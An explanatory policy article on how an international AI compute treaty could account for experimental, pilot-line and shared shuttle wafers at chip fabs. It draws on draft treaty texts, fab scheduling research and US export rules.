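# Engineering lots, pilot lines and shared shuttle wafers in the wafer accounts of an AI compute treaty

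## What is a wafer account, and which wafers fall outside ordinary product records?

Computer chips are made from thin discs of silicon called wafers, in factories called fabs. A wafer account is a record of the wafers a fab has started, has in process, has finished, has scrapped and has shipped. A treaty would require each fab to keep this record and open it to inspectors. Wafer accounts are one of several proposals for limiting the computing power anyone can use for artificial intelligence (AI). The most capable AI systems need thousands of specialised chips that very few companies can make, so a government that distrusts a rival's promises about AI has reason to start by counting wafers at the fab.

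No AI compute treaty is in force. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026) was still exploring how far China and the United States could cooperate on AI verification.

At its simplest, the account is a sum that has to balance over any period:

*wafers in process at the start + wafers started − wafers scrapped − wafers finished = wafers in process at the end*

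Suppose, with invented figures, that a fab has 90,000 wafers in process on the first of the month, starts 30,000 more, scraps 600 and finishes 29,000. It should then have 90,400 in process on the last day. If inspectors find 90,100, they need to ask about the missing 300. They can use a similar sum to track finished wafers from the fab's store to its loading dock.

For most wafers, inspectors can check the fab's figures against records held outside the fab. A company that ordered 2,000 wafers of a phone chip, for example, has its own purchase order, invoice and delivery note. Experimental and shared wafers have only partial matching records or none, so an account of them could add up and still be wrong.

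### From blank wafer to packaged chip

Advanced fabs work on wafers 300 mm across. A wafer start is the release of a blank wafer into the process. Wafers travel in lots, usually of up to 25, in sealed pods that an overhead track carries between machines. The machines build up the chips in layers. One lays down a film, another coats the film with a light-sensitive resist, a scanner projects a pattern onto the resist, and further machines etch away or chemically alter whatever the pattern leaves exposed. An advanced chip takes many hundreds of such steps. A lot can take around three months to go through them, so a fab has far more wafers in process than it starts in a month.

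The pattern for each layer is on a mask, or reticle, a plate that works rather like a photographic negative. All the masks for a chip make up its mask set. A set for the newest processes costs millions of dollars and can print only the patterns drawn on it.

A scanner prints a wafer one rectangle at a time, moving the wafer between exposures. This rectangle, called the exposure field, measures at most 26 by 33 mm, or 858 square millimetres, on current standard scanners. Each separate chip on the wafer is a die. Dozens of small dies can fit in one field, but the largest accelerator dies, which are the main processors in AI chips, nearly fill it.

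A 300 mm wafer holds about sixty whole fields of full size. Its area, some 70,700 square millimetres, equals that of about 82 fields, but fewer fit because rectangles leave gaps at the edge of a circle and the outermost few millimetres are unusable. With a 3 mm margin, a regular grid gives 57 whole fields if the wafer's centre lies in the middle of a field, 58 or 60 if it lies halfway along a side, and 64 if it lies at a corner where four fields meet. For the largest dies, that means about sixty chips per wafer before subtracting defective ones.

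Once the last layer is in place, fine probes test each die electrically. A saw or laser then cuts the wafer up, and the dies that passed go on to packaging. An accelerator die has to be packaged beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, without which most AI chips are of little use. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, count only three makers of that memory (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) and describe Taiwan's TSMC as dominant in the packaging. So a wafer that leaves a fab with good accelerator dies still needs cutting, memory and packaging before those dies can be used in an AI computer, but it already carries the part that only a handful of fabs can make.

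### Engineering lots, pilot lines and shuttles

An ordinary product lot carries one design for one customer, who expects to receive it. Three kinds of wafer depart from this pattern.

An engineering lot is a batch of wafers that a fab's engineers, or a chip designer's engineers working with them, run to develop or test a process, product or machine rather than to fill an order. A pilot line is a line that a chipmaker or research institute builds to develop a process, or prove it at small scale, before volume production. A shuttle, or multi-project wafer, is a run in which a manufacturer or broker puts several customers' designs on one mask set, so that universities, start-ups and design teams can get samples without each paying for their own set.

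The missing records differ from case to case. An engineering lot may have no outside buyer, in which case the fab's own statement is the only evidence of whether the wafers went to a laboratory, into storage or to scrap. The same may be true of a large share of the wafers processed on a pilot line. A shuttle has customers, but each of them ordered a few dozen samples of one small design, and none can confirm what the whole wafer contained or how many wafers the manufacturer ran.

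Many experimental wafers are short-loop wafers, which go through only some of the process steps, enough to test a new etching recipe, for example. They cannot yield working chips, so they could not be used to hide any. The concern is with full-flow wafers, which go through every step. Engineering lots take up a minority of a production fab's capacity, but one full-flow lot of 25 wafers has room for about 1,500 full-size dies.

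### What the draft agreement asks of a fab

The main treaty text to test these wafers against is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that wants governments to halt the development of AI far beyond human ability. The draft articles are written for a coalition led by the United States and China, with a Coalition Technical Body to coordinate monitoring. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues offer their numbers as best guesses, open to revision.

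Article IV covers training, the computation that produces an AI model, and measures it in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Developers would have to report any training run above 10²² operations beforehand and obtain written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on the site. The article would ban training above 10²⁴ operations unless the Technical Body authorises an exception, for uses such as medical technology. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues place near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is already above that ceiling.

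Article V is meant to prevent such training from being done in secret. It measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre AI chip. Any cluster above sixteen H100-equivalents must be in a declared, monitored facility. This threshold is based partly on how long a cluster of that size would take to train a model. An H100 running at half its peak speed in a low-precision number format performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so sixteen of them need 7.3 days to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. At that rate, about 390 H100s would reach 10²⁴ in thirty days. The threshold is also well below the number of full-size fields on a single wafer.

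Under Article VI, the Technical Body would coordinate monitoring of chip production so that every new AI chip is tracked from the moment it is made until it is installed in a declared cluster. Monitoring starts with fabrication and covers logic dies, high-bandwidth memory, testing, packaging and assembly. Where tracking is not feasible or not in place, production of AI chips halts until the Technical Body declares the arrangements acceptable. The coalition's Executive Council, whose initial members include the United States and China, may also limit total annual production. The limit is meant to let owners replace ageing chips and expand modestly, without building up a stock that would help a country race ahead after leaving the agreement.

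These obligations are demanding, but they rest on terms that nobody has defined yet. Bracketed notes in Article VI leave the monitoring methods and the precise meanings of "AI chip production facilities", "AI chips" and "relevant hardware" to an annex that does not exist. Article VI contains nothing about research wafers.

It is normal to put such matters in an annex. Scher and colleagues compare their approach to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which left each country to settle the details of inspection with the International Atomic Energy Agency. But the definitions would determine which pilot lines the treaty covers. The article applies to plants "potentially producing" AI chips. Read broadly, that includes any pilot line with an advanced enough process, and a line that inspectors cannot track would have to stop making AI chips, including test samples. Under a narrow reading, the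 same line would be treated as a laboratory, and nobody would count its wafers.

The boundaries of a facility can also be disputed. The research firm SemiAnalysis describes two fabs belonging to SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer, that are connected by an automated overhead track for moving wafers. They effectively operate as one fab, but American export rules treat them as separate, and only one is on the US list of restricted entities. A treaty annex that exempted research buildings would encourage manufacturers to link them to production fabs in the same way.

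AI chips are harder to identify on a wafer than after packaging. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to recognise current AI chips by features such as their large high-bandwidth memory and their specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. But manufacturers attach the memory to the die only at packaging. A wafer shows only the circuit layout, so an inspector would need access to the design, or a close look at the silicon, to tell an accelerator from another large processor. The commentary leaves open whether test samples count towards an annual production limit.

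Two other parts of the draft address related problems but leave the gap open. Article V counts broken, defective and surplus AI chips as working chips until the Technical Body arranges certification of their destruction. A similar rule for wafers would put a fab's scrap under supervision, but this one applies to chips and belongs to the article on clusters. Article VIII restricts research into better ways of fabricating AI chips and into more powerful or efficient designs for them, so it might make some engineering lots unlawful. The restriction depends on the subject of the research, regardless of the number of wafers. An engineering lot run to find out why an established process has begun to produce more bad dies is hardly an advance in fabrication, but it could carry as many accelerators as any other lot.

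### Fab inspection in the other proposals

Other writers on verification describe in more detail what inspectors would do inside a fab. A year before the draft agreement appeared, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rated the inspection and continuous monitoring of fabs as highly feasible and achievable in less than a year. Inspectors, cameras, employee interviews and inventory audits would establish that a plant has the capacity it claims and makes nothing unauthorised. An inventory audit resembles a wafer account, but they leave the details of production tracking to future work. They also propose that inspectors test randomly selected chips during development, several times if necessary. This is the closest they come to discussing engineering lots, but the tests would confirm that built-in governance features work as designed,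 not establish how many development chips a fab has made or what became of them.

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest a check that does not rely on the fab's own records. Inspectors could work out the most chips a fab could produce from its floor area or its number of lithography machines (the scanners that print the patterns). This is useful against a fab that understates its total output, because each scanner can expose only so many wafers a day. It does little to separate research wafers from production wafers, since both go through the same scanners. Their other suggestion, examining a sample of chips midway through production, is more promising for that purpose, provided that inspectors may also sample engineering lots. They expect evasion at fabs to take the form of concealing manufacturing capability, which suggests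 a hidden production line more than a falsely labelled lot on a declared line.

The fullest list of measures borrows from nuclear safeguards. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, sketches a hypothetical scheme, which he is careful not to call a policy suggestion, with six measures for cutting-edge fabs:

- accountancy reports on AI chips and chip-making machines
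- inspections for undeclared machines
- inspections for tampering and diversion
- verification of the plant's design information
- continuous monitoring of its perimeter and gates
- instruments in the production line itself

In-line instruments could register a wafer regardless of what the fab calls it. But the scheme's accountancy reports cover chips and machines but not wafers, so if a wafer never became a declared chip, there would be no entry to compare with the instrument's reading. Adding wafers to the reports would close most of this gap.

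In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten survey eight proposals and find fab inspections in only three: the two papers from 2024 just described, and *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, which they also list under production tracking. They find production caps in only two, the draft agreement and a proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues. They list *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), under production tracking but not under fab inspections, which fits its subject, how to oversee the use of thousands of AI chips that already exist.

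For new chips, Koopmanschap and Barten recommend much the same regime as Article VI. Every chip in scope is tracked from fabrication to installation, and any fab that cannot be tracked stops producing. They judge this sufficient today, mainly because there are so few plants that governments could halt them all in the worst case. The weak points they discuss are chip theft, for instance in transport, and covert fabs, which they consider infeasible to build for now. They do not discuss a declared fab misdescribing its own wafers. This is arguably easier, because the cleanroom, scanners and staff are already in place and lawful.

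How difficult research wafers would be for a treaty to handle also depends on which rule inspectors enforce. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) gives the examples of a cap on the number of chips a fab may produce and a requirement that it manufacture only authorised designs. Engineering lots complicate a cap because someone has to decide whether test chips count towards it. The authorised-designs rule would be hardest to apply to shuttles, because a single wafer may carry dozens of designs, most of them unrelated to AI.

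A treaty annex could exempt research wafers, on the grounds that chipmakers have to experiment and the quantities are modest. It could cap them, letting a fab run a fixed number each year and answer questions only about any above that number. Or it could require fabs to declare each one in the same account as the product wafers, with a stated purpose and a record of what finally happened to it. The right choice depends on how many of these wafers a fab runs and how many working accelerators could leave the fab on them.

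## How much of a fab's work is experimental, and how is it recorded?

Chipmakers do not publish counts of their experimental wafers, so most estimates come from research on factory scheduling. *Integrated Planning of Production and Engineering Activities in Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Ziarnetzky, Mönch and colleagues, 2019) says that engineering lots can take up to 30 percent of a fab's capacity. The paper cites three earlier works for this figure and reports no measurement of its own. Two of its four authors work at Infineon, a German chipmaker, which makes the figure somewhat more credible.

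The oldest source for the figure is a 1995 book on fab performance by Atherton and Atherton. Leachman, Kang and Lin's *SLIM* (2002) describes how Samsung cut the time it needed to make memory chips from more than 80 days to less than 30 between 1996 and 1999. The most recent source, a 2011 paper by Crist and Uzsoy, studies scheduling with a computer simulation of a scaled-down fab. So the figure rests on fabs of the 1990s and on a simulation that is now fifteen years old. It is also an upper limit ("up to"), so a treaty writer can't assume it is the typical share at a modern fab.

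In newer papers, the figures for experimental work are mostly assumptions. Ziarnetzky and colleagues, for example, assumed in their simulation that engineering lots were 10 percent of the lots in process. Actual counts exist for one Intel line in 1998, where experiments made up between 10 and 16 percent of the work.

### Machine time and wafer starts

In this research, "capacity" means machine time, especially on the lithography machines, which are so expensive that fabs try to keep them as the bottleneck. A wafer account instead counts wafers, and the two measures can differ widely because an experimental lot may occupy a machine for much longer than a product lot or may barely use it.

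The Intel line was at a fab called D2 in Santa Clara. Rastogi (1999) studied the fab for six months for an MIT master's thesis, *Increasing Experiment Velocity in a Production Environment*. To simulate one group of lithography machines there, Rastogi allowed a production lot about 15 minutes for its first wafer and 3.24 minutes for each one after that. A full lot of 25 therefore took about 93 minutes, or 3.7 minutes a wafer. Experiments were slower. Engineers often sent one wafer ahead of the rest to check the machine's settings, and for an early development lot this occupied the machine for 150 minutes if no engineer was there to supervise, as long as forty production wafers would take.

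Manda and Uzsoy (2019), in *Optimzing Engineering and Production Lots During Product Transitions in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, assume that an engineering lot takes 800 minutes on average and a production lot 80. Their model has only one machine and they do not present it as a picture of any real fab, but the ratio is useful for seeing what 30 percent might mean. If engineering lots take a share *m* of machine time, and each needs *r* times as long as a production lot, then their share of all lots started is

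*m / (m + r(1 − m))*

With *m* at 30 percent and *r* at 10, engineering lots are about 4 percent of lots started. If they take twice as long as production lots, they are 18 percent. If they are mostly short-loop lots that need a fifth of the usual machine time, they are 68 percent. Engineering lots also tend to be smaller, so their share of wafers would be lower than their share of lots. A fab with *m* at 30 percent could therefore be starting very few experimental wafers, or mostly experimental wafers, few of which could become chips.

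The experimental share of wafers in process also differs from the experimental share of wafer starts. By Little's law, the average number of wafers in process equals the rate of starts multiplied by the average time a wafer spends in the fab. An experimental wafer that stays for six months therefore adds twice as much to that average as a product wafer that leaves after three, although each counts as one start.

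Even the share of machine time recorded as engineering depends on local habits. In INFICON's *FabTime Newsletter* (2025), written for fab managers, a reader from a mask factory described a running argument with its process engineers. The factory logged experimental lots as "productive" time and kept "engineering" time for checks after a breakdown. The editor, Jennifer Robinson, would count the time engineers spend running their own experiments on a machine as engineering time, but would usually count it as productive time when the production team runs a lot that the engineers own. She suspected that fabs disagree about this. Two factories doing identical work could therefore report quite different engineering shares in good faith.

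### Which engineering lots can yield chips

Ziarnetzky and colleagues divide engineering lots into four types. The table also lists the numbers they chose for their simulation, in which a normal production lot has 48 wafers and most engineering lots have 24.

| Type of lot | What the wafers go through | Working chips? | Lots per 100 in process | Wafers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Every step | Yes | 90 | 4,320 |
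| Full product | Every step, some of them slower than usual | Yes | 3 | 72 |
| Partial technology | Selected steps in the metal wiring | No | 5 | 120 |
| Machine verification | Steps up to the second visit to lithography | No | 1 | 2 |
| New machine | Steps up to the second visit to lithography | No | 1 | 24 |

Full-product lots, which engineers run to develop a new product, are the only engineering lots that go through the whole process. In this simulated fab, engineering lots are 10 percent of lots but about 5 percent of wafers, and engineering wafers that could become chips are 1.6 percent of all wafers. At that rate, the invented fab with 90,000 wafers in process would have about 1,400 of them. The 3 percent behind this result is an assumption, and a fab preparing several new products at once could run many more full-product lots.

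The "no" for partial-technology lots also depends on what the wafers carried at the start. Metal wiring is added after the transistors, so a lot that undergoes only the wiring steps yields no working chips if it began as blank silicon. If its wafers already carried transistors from an earlier lot, the same steps could complete a chip. Only a record of each wafer's whole history would distinguish the two cases.

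Three other kinds of lot do not have a row of their own, but they matter more to a treaty than most of those that do:

- A qualification lot supplies chips for the endurance tests that a product has to pass before general sale.
- For a corner lot, engineers push the process to the edges of its permitted range, so that the transistors come out slightly too fast or too slow, and see whether the design still works. If the design is sound, most of the chips do.
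- In risk production, a customer orders wafers before the process or the design has passed its tests, and accepts that they may turn out to be useless.

All of these use the real product's masks and go through every step. For accelerators, that means accelerator dies.

Chips from engineering lots can also be sold. Ziarnetzky and colleagues treat all engineering lots as unsaleable to keep their model simple, but they note that saleable samples exist in practice. Manda and Uzsoy make the same simplification. A fab can start 25 wafers as a trial, find that the chips are good, and ship them to a customer after changing only the paperwork.

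### Pentium IIs and experiments on one line

D2, the smaller of Intel's two development fabs, took new processes from early trials to the point where a larger fab could run them in volume. While Rastogi was there, D2 was making Pentium II processors for sale, preparing one generation of flash memory for transfer to another fab and starting to develop the next. Intel had designed all three processes to use the same machines, so production and experiments shared one line.

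This arrangement gave the experiments a realistic setting and kept the factory busy. It also helped D2 in Intel's internal rankings, which compared fabs on cost per wafer and other measures. D2's official purpose was development, but three-quarters of its staff worked on production.

Rastogi puts experiments at 10 percent of what went through the fab. The lot histories in the thesis suggest a higher share, at least on the seven lithography machines that printed the five most critical layers. About 7,180 wafers a week passed through them, and 1,117 of those, or 16 percent, were for experiments. These figures count passes through a machine, not wafer starts, since the same wafer came back for each layer. The production count comes from a single week.

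Experiments on the Pentium II process, which was already producing chips for sale, accounted for 665 of the 1,117, or about 60 percent. Most were small adjustments to get more good chips from each wafer. Another 379 belonged to the flash memory that was nearly ready for transfer, and only 74 to the newest process.

D2 sorted its lots into numbered priority classes. Classes 1 and 2 were for the most urgent lots, and the fab would hold a machine open for a lot in class 1. Most experiments were in class 3. Monitor wafers, which check that machines are working properly, were in class 4, and ordinary production was at the bottom, in class 6. In 1998, staff had to move a class 3 lot to the front of a queue once it had waited six hours.

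An engineer who wanted to run an experiment first drew up a split table, a plan of what would be done to each group of wafers in the lot. Some engineers just handed over "a scrap of paper with scribbles". A group called Integration turned the plan into a route, the list of steps the lot would follow, then arranged the masks and collected signatures from the people responsible for the machines. Another group entered the route in the manufacturing execution system, the software that records where each lot is and which steps it has been through.

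Every Wednesday afternoon, an Experiment Review Committee checked that the lots matched their routes and that the plans for splitting and rejoining them were sound. Production Control then checked whether the fab had room for more experimental wafers, entered the product, route and owner, and assigned lot numbers to blank wafers. Setup took two days to a week, compared with about eight weeks to make a chip, and engineers had to repeat it whenever they changed the experiment.

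These records would help an inspector, because D2 recorded the plan, the route, the masks and the owner before any wafer started. But Intel had built the procedure to protect production. The committee was concerned with whether an experiment would disrupt the line, and the steps that Rastogi documents end at wafer start, so they include no check on what happened to the chips. D2 also wrote no formal specification for an experimental step, because specifications were permanent and the steps were temporary. Rastogi recommended a simpler procedure partly to stop engineers from trying to get around the existing one.

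D2 also limited how many experimental wafers could be in the fab at one time, which is the closest thing in the published record to the cap that a treaty might impose. The limit had a loophole, because wafers in lots on long-term hold did not count toward it. Engineers could put a lot on hold to make room for new experiments, then later return it to the line.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the limit was 1,000 experimental wafers and the fab had reached it. Engineers could put 200 wafers on hold, start 200 new ones, and then bring back the first 200. The fab would then have 1,200 experimental wafers on the line, even though nobody had started a wafer while the count was at the limit. Rastogi calls the hold policy a loophole that disrupted planning, but allows that it might be necessary. Managers knew about it and were still debating whether held lots should count.

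The problem at D2 arose because engineers wanted to run more experiments than the limit allowed, not because anyone was evading an inspector. A treaty's wafer account can avoid it by continuing to count held wafers as wafers in process, as the balancing sum already does. The account should also list them separately, with the date each hold began. Otherwise, a fab could build up a large stock of nearly finished wafers while its total still balanced.

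### How fabs schedule experiments

Fabs often move experiments to the front of the queue because engineers are waiting for the results. In Rastogi's simulation, when lots could use any suitable machine, giving experiments priority cut their average wait from 5.2 hours to 3.1, while the wait for production lots rose only from 3.2 hours to 3.8. Under a different rule for assigning lots to machines, giving experiments priority raised production lots' average wait from 2.7 hours to 5.5.

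Fab staff call any lot with this kind of priority a hot lot. According to FabTime (2018), a company that sold software for tracking how long lots take, hot lots multiply the time that other lots take by at least 1 / (1 − *h*), where *h* is the share of a machine's time that hot lots use. On a machine that is busy 85 percent of the time, making 10 percent of the lots hot slows the others by about 9 percent, and making 25 percent hot slows them by about 27 percent. FabTime advises most fabs to keep hot lots to between 5 and 10 percent of the wafers in process, and says 5 percent is a common target. It advises running no more than one or two of the most urgent lots at a time, which a member of staff may escort through the fab.

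That 5 percent is a poor estimate of experimental work, because a priority code shows how quickly someone wants a lot, which is weak evidence of what the lot is for. Hot lots include late customer orders as well as research lots and the first wafers of a new product, and some experiments run at normal priority. Fabs also change a lot's priority partway through production.

Crist and Uzsoy compared several ways of dividing the bottleneck machines between production and engineering. Ziarnetzky and colleagues take four rules from their paper:

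- run production lots first
- run engineering lots first
- reserve fixed periods for engineering
- set a daily number of engineering lots, and switch to them once that many are waiting

Several of them could be the best choice, depending on a company's priorities, as Neuner, Haeussler and colleagues (2022) summarise the result in *Putting a Price Tag on Hot Lots and Expediting in Semiconductor Manufacturing*. They use a standard scaled-down fab model of the same sort, with eleven groups of machines and a longest product route of 22 steps. Managers of the real fab it was based on had checked the model, but its routes are far shorter than an advanced chip's, so simulations like these are better for comparing rules than for estimating how much engineering a modern fab does.

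When Ziarnetzky and colleagues simulated the rules, the worst was the one that reserved fixed periods for engineering, in this case two periods of 8.4 hours a week, or a tenth of the time. Planning production and engineering together, and letting the amount of engineering vary, raised profit by 14 percent when the bottleneck was 70 percent busy and by 23 percent when it was 90 percent busy. The more profitable plans also released more engineering lots. Some of this advantage comes from the assumption that experiments make machines more productive later, but that is a large part of why fabs run them. An honest fab may therefore run many more experiments in one month than in the next, and an inspector should not treat a jump as a sign of cheating.

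### Why experimental lots are hard to book

FabTime (2006) reports that development lots are often small, sometimes a single wafer, that engineers split them, merge them and put them on hold, and that their yields are usually poor at first. This makes them harder to account for than lots with a fixed size, a fixed route and an owner whose name explains the lot's purpose.

Splitting is the easiest of these problems to solve. Engineers might divide a lot of 25 wafers into child lots of one, eight and sixteen, treat each differently and rejoin them later. A count of lots would go from one to three and back to one, although no wafer had arrived or left. Counting wafers fixes this, but only if each wafer has its own identity in the record. Otherwise someone could swap one for a wafer from another lot and the total would still be 25.

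Lot size is not a reliable clue to a lot's purpose either. At D2, half of the early development lots that reached the lithography machines had nine wafers or fewer, but half of the experimental lots on the Pentium II process had the full 25. About a tenth of production lots arrived as single wafers, sent ahead to test the settings.

Routes can change after a lot has started. D2's engineers could add, remove or alter steps, so a lot first recorded as a short-loop experiment might later receive the remaining steps and become a full-flow lot. The account would need to show the steps each wafer actually went through, as well as the plan the fab first approved.

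Poor yields make losses harder to judge. If a mature product line scraps a fifth of its wafers, managers will want to know why. The same loss in a new process may be normal, and inspectors would have no settled figure to compare it with.

The most awkward problem is the owner code, the field that assigns a lot to manufacturing, engineering or development. FabTime's software could use it to report on development lots separately only if the fab gave them their own code. Where development and production shared a code, FabTime suggested sorting by product or product family instead. That works for a product still in development, but it would not have worked for the largest group of experiments at D2, which ran on the same process as the Pentium IIs that Intel was selling. This is the case that matters for a treaty, because an experiment on an accelerator already in production yields accelerators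 that a buyer could use immediately.

Fabs differ in what they call "engineering" work. Ziarnetzky and colleagues use "engineering lot" for either an experiment on a product or a check on a machine. At D2, "engineering wafers" were only the ones that checked machines, and experiments came under "technical development". Inspectors who asked for a list of engineering wafers would therefore get experiments and machine checks from a fab using the first definition, but only machine checks from D2. Staff at D2 could also set a special-processing flag on an experimental lot, but this was up to whoever set up the experiment until the lithography group decided to require it.

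A fab's records are sometimes split between systems. Wolfspeed, an American manufacturer of silicon carbide chips, ran two separate manufacturing execution systems at its North Carolina factory, according to INFICON, which sold it the software that combined them. Before the systems were combined, Wolfspeed had trouble compiling figures for all the wafers in the factory, even though it had customers waiting for them and so a stronger commercial reason to track them than a research cleanroom has.

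## When does a pilot line count as a factory?

A treaty must first settle which plants need a wafer account. An ordinary production fab clearly does, but a pilot line is harder to classify because it has many of the same machines and may sell some chips.

Pilot lines range from public laboratories to factories that have not opened yet. Imec, a research institute in Leuven, Belgium, runs NanoIC, a line for developing processes beyond 2 nanometres. It costs about €2.5 billion and has European Union support. (Nanometre figures once described the size of a transistor's parts but are now mostly labels for successive generations of process, or nodes.) Like imec, CEA-Leti in Grenoble, France, and the Albany NanoTech Complex in New York State develop processes with industrial partners, and none of the three exists to sell chips in volume.

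Large chipmakers have their own development sites. TSMC opened a research centre in Hsinchu, Taiwan, in 2023, and Samsung began installing machines in a new research complex at Giheung, South Korea, in late 2024. Intel develops its processes in Hillsboro, Oregon, but in 2024 it was also making server processors for sale there, as it had once made Pentium IIs at D2. Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022 with government backing, began running a pilot line in Hokkaido in April 2025 and plans to turn it into a volume factory on the same site in 2027.

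The wafer capacity of such lines is seldom public. *Simulation of a Semiconductor Manufacturing Research and Development Cleanroom* (Loriferne, Berthoux and colleagues, 2025) plots how many process steps CEA-Leti's cleanroom completes each day, but leaves the numbers off the axis for confidentiality. *Analysis of Production Control Methods for Semiconductor Research and Development Fabs* (Ramamurthi, Kuhl and Hirschman, 2005) gives figures for a simulated research fab based on a university laboratory in Rochester, New York. The simulated fab started 128 or 154 lots a year, depending on how busy it was. Even if every lot had 25 wafers, it would have started at most about 320 wafers a month.

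### Auditing CEA-Leti's cleanroom

CEA-Leti has about 2,500 lots in process at any time, for hundreds of different products. Loriferne and colleagues describe the lots as nearly unique, although by these figures, several lots share a product on average. Each lot may follow its own route through the machines, and the route changes as the work goes on. Engineers often write the recipe for a step (the machine's settings) by hand, because the step is too new for the manufacturing execution system to have one. That software enforces fixed recipes in a production fab, but at CEA-Leti it has to let engineers change them on the spot, and they can bypass the automation.

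An auditor could not tell how many wafers were in 2,500 lots, because a lot can hold anywhere from 1 to 25. The total could be anywhere from 2,500 to 62,500.

Split lots are harder to track in the records. Engineers often take a few wafers out of a lot to test a step before risking the rest. Loriferne and colleagues call these wafers "son lots", and the software does not always track them separately. It may count their processing as part of the parent lot's time at that step, so the record can show the lot in one place while its wafers are in two. In the simulation, however, the parent lot cannot start its next step while a son lot is still out. If the real cleanroom follows this rule, an auditor can check just before that next step that every wafer has been returned or scrapped.

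Engineers also split some lots permanently to try two versions of a process, so each wafer's earlier history has to be kept with it in a new lot.

An auditor also could not look for lots that depart from the approved route, as one could in a production fab. CEA-Leti has no formal specification of which machines and recipes suit a given operation, and engineers choose from experience, so an unusual step is no cause for suspicion. Repetition might be, because twenty lots with the same masks and long route would look normal in a production fab but odd in a cleanroom where nearly every lot is different.

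Some features of the line would make it easier to audit. It has only one or a few machines of each type, and a handful in each area handle most of the work, so monitoring those would cover much of the activity. Staff also have to reconfigure machines to change the wafer size, the materials or the permitted level of contamination, and they schedule these changes in periods called campaigns. Each campaign has a start date and a list of functions to switch on or off, which an auditor could compare with the lot histories. Because CEA-Leti works to order, somebody should be expecting the results of each job.

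Loriferne and colleagues built their simulation with four years of machine data, and it closely matched the cleanroom's actual daily activity over about two months in early 2025. An inspector could use a similar model to check whether the declared lots would account for how busy the machines have been. But breakdowns and holds make daily activity vary so much that a few extra lots among 2,500 would probably go unnoticed.

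### Development and production in American law

American regulators already separate development from production. As of August 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that controls exports of sensitive technology, defines "development" as all stages "prior to serial production". Its examples include testing prototypes and "pilot production schemes". It defines "production" as "all production stages", including product engineering, manufacture, inspection and testing.

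Two other sets of American rules use nearly the same wording, the arms export rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (*Development, production, and related terms*) and the Treasury's rules on investment abroad (*Develop*, 2024). Anyone drafting a treaty annex who looked for a ready-made definition would probably find this one, which carries the assumption that pilot production is not yet production. The definition also does not specify how many wafers mark the start of serial production.

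The consequences are clearest in section 744.23 of the export regulations, the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule on "advanced-node integrated circuits". In the version dated February 2025, a supplier needs a licence for any item under American export jurisdiction if it knows two things:

- the item will be used in the development or production of chips
- it is going to a facility in China, or another country on the rule's list, where production of advanced chips occurs

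Development counts for the first condition but not for the second. Suppose a supplier sells a machine to a Chinese pilot line that makes only 5-nanometre prototypes. The machine will be used in development, so the first condition is met. But if everything the line does comes before serial production, no production occurs there, and the second condition is not met. This rule would therefore not cover the sale, though other American controls might still block it, because some apply to particular machines or named companies.

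The Bureau confirmed in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2023) that "facility" includes research fabs that may not manufacture in volume. Someone also asked whether a research fab counts as a facility where production occurs if it makes only prototypes, does not intend to sell them and cannot do serial production. The Bureau did not decide, and invited the questioner to send more details, for example by requesting an advisory opinion.

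The Bureau is stricter when a supplier knows that a plant produces chips but not how advanced they are. In *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), it confirmed that the supplier then needs a licence for chipmaking equipment, materials, software and technology. It added that the rule would affect Chinese companies less if they were open about their capabilities. This is a sensible default for a treaty too, because it gives the plant's operator a reason to let inspectors in. But the Bureau's version applies only if the plant produces some kind of chip, so a line that only develops chips might escape it as well.

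The CHIPS Act of 2022, which subsidises chipmaking in the United States, offers a different model. Companies that take the subsidies accept limits on expanding in China and other "countries of concern". In applying those limits, the Code of Federal Regulations defines fabrication as forming devices such as transistors on a wafer. The definition does not depend on purpose, sales or scale, so a pilot line is fabricating chips as soon as it makes transistors. The same rules define research and development to include "experimental production", so a single lot can be both fabrication and research.

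The overlap matters less here, because the limit on expansion depends on capacity, which the rules measure in wafer starts per year for a fab. An existing plant has made a "material expansion" if new cleanroom space, a new production line or other added space raises its capacity by more than 5 percent. A new plant counts at any size.

The owner of a fab that starts 30,000 wafers a month could extend it with a pilot line of 1,500 a month, or 5 percent, without making a material expansion. The owner could not put the same line in a new plant next door. The definition of material expansion also doesn't cover growth that comes from better use of existing space, so a treaty that borrowed it would need to count wafer starts from every source.

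### Two buildings and a bridge

All these rules depend on where one facility ends and the next begins. Two SMIC fabs joined by an overhead wafer track show how this can go wrong. According to *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, a SemiAnalysis article by Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024), one fab was on the US list of restricted entities (the Entity List) and worked on advanced AI chips, while the other officially ran only older processes and so could import machines that its neighbour could not.

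Patel and colleagues found it hard to believe that the two shared nothing. Their suspicion is reasonable, but it is based on the layout of the site, not on a record of any machine or wafer crossing the bridge. They also describe pairs of fabs with no bridge. For example, Pengjin, a start-up free to import nearly all advanced Western equipment, was building its cleanroom across the street from PXW, a producer of advanced chips on the Entity List.

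In December 2024, about five weeks after the article appeared, the Bureau issued guidance in the Federal Register (2024). Each building still counts as a separate facility by default. But if buildings are physically connected so that chip production can run across them, and one makes advanced chips, exporters must treat them as a single facility unless they can show that the destination building does not make such chips. In a case like SMIC's, the burden of proof has therefore moved to the exporter. The guidance does not make Pengjin and PXW a single facility, because a street is not a physical connection, even though someone could carry a sealed pod of wafers across it in a few minutes.

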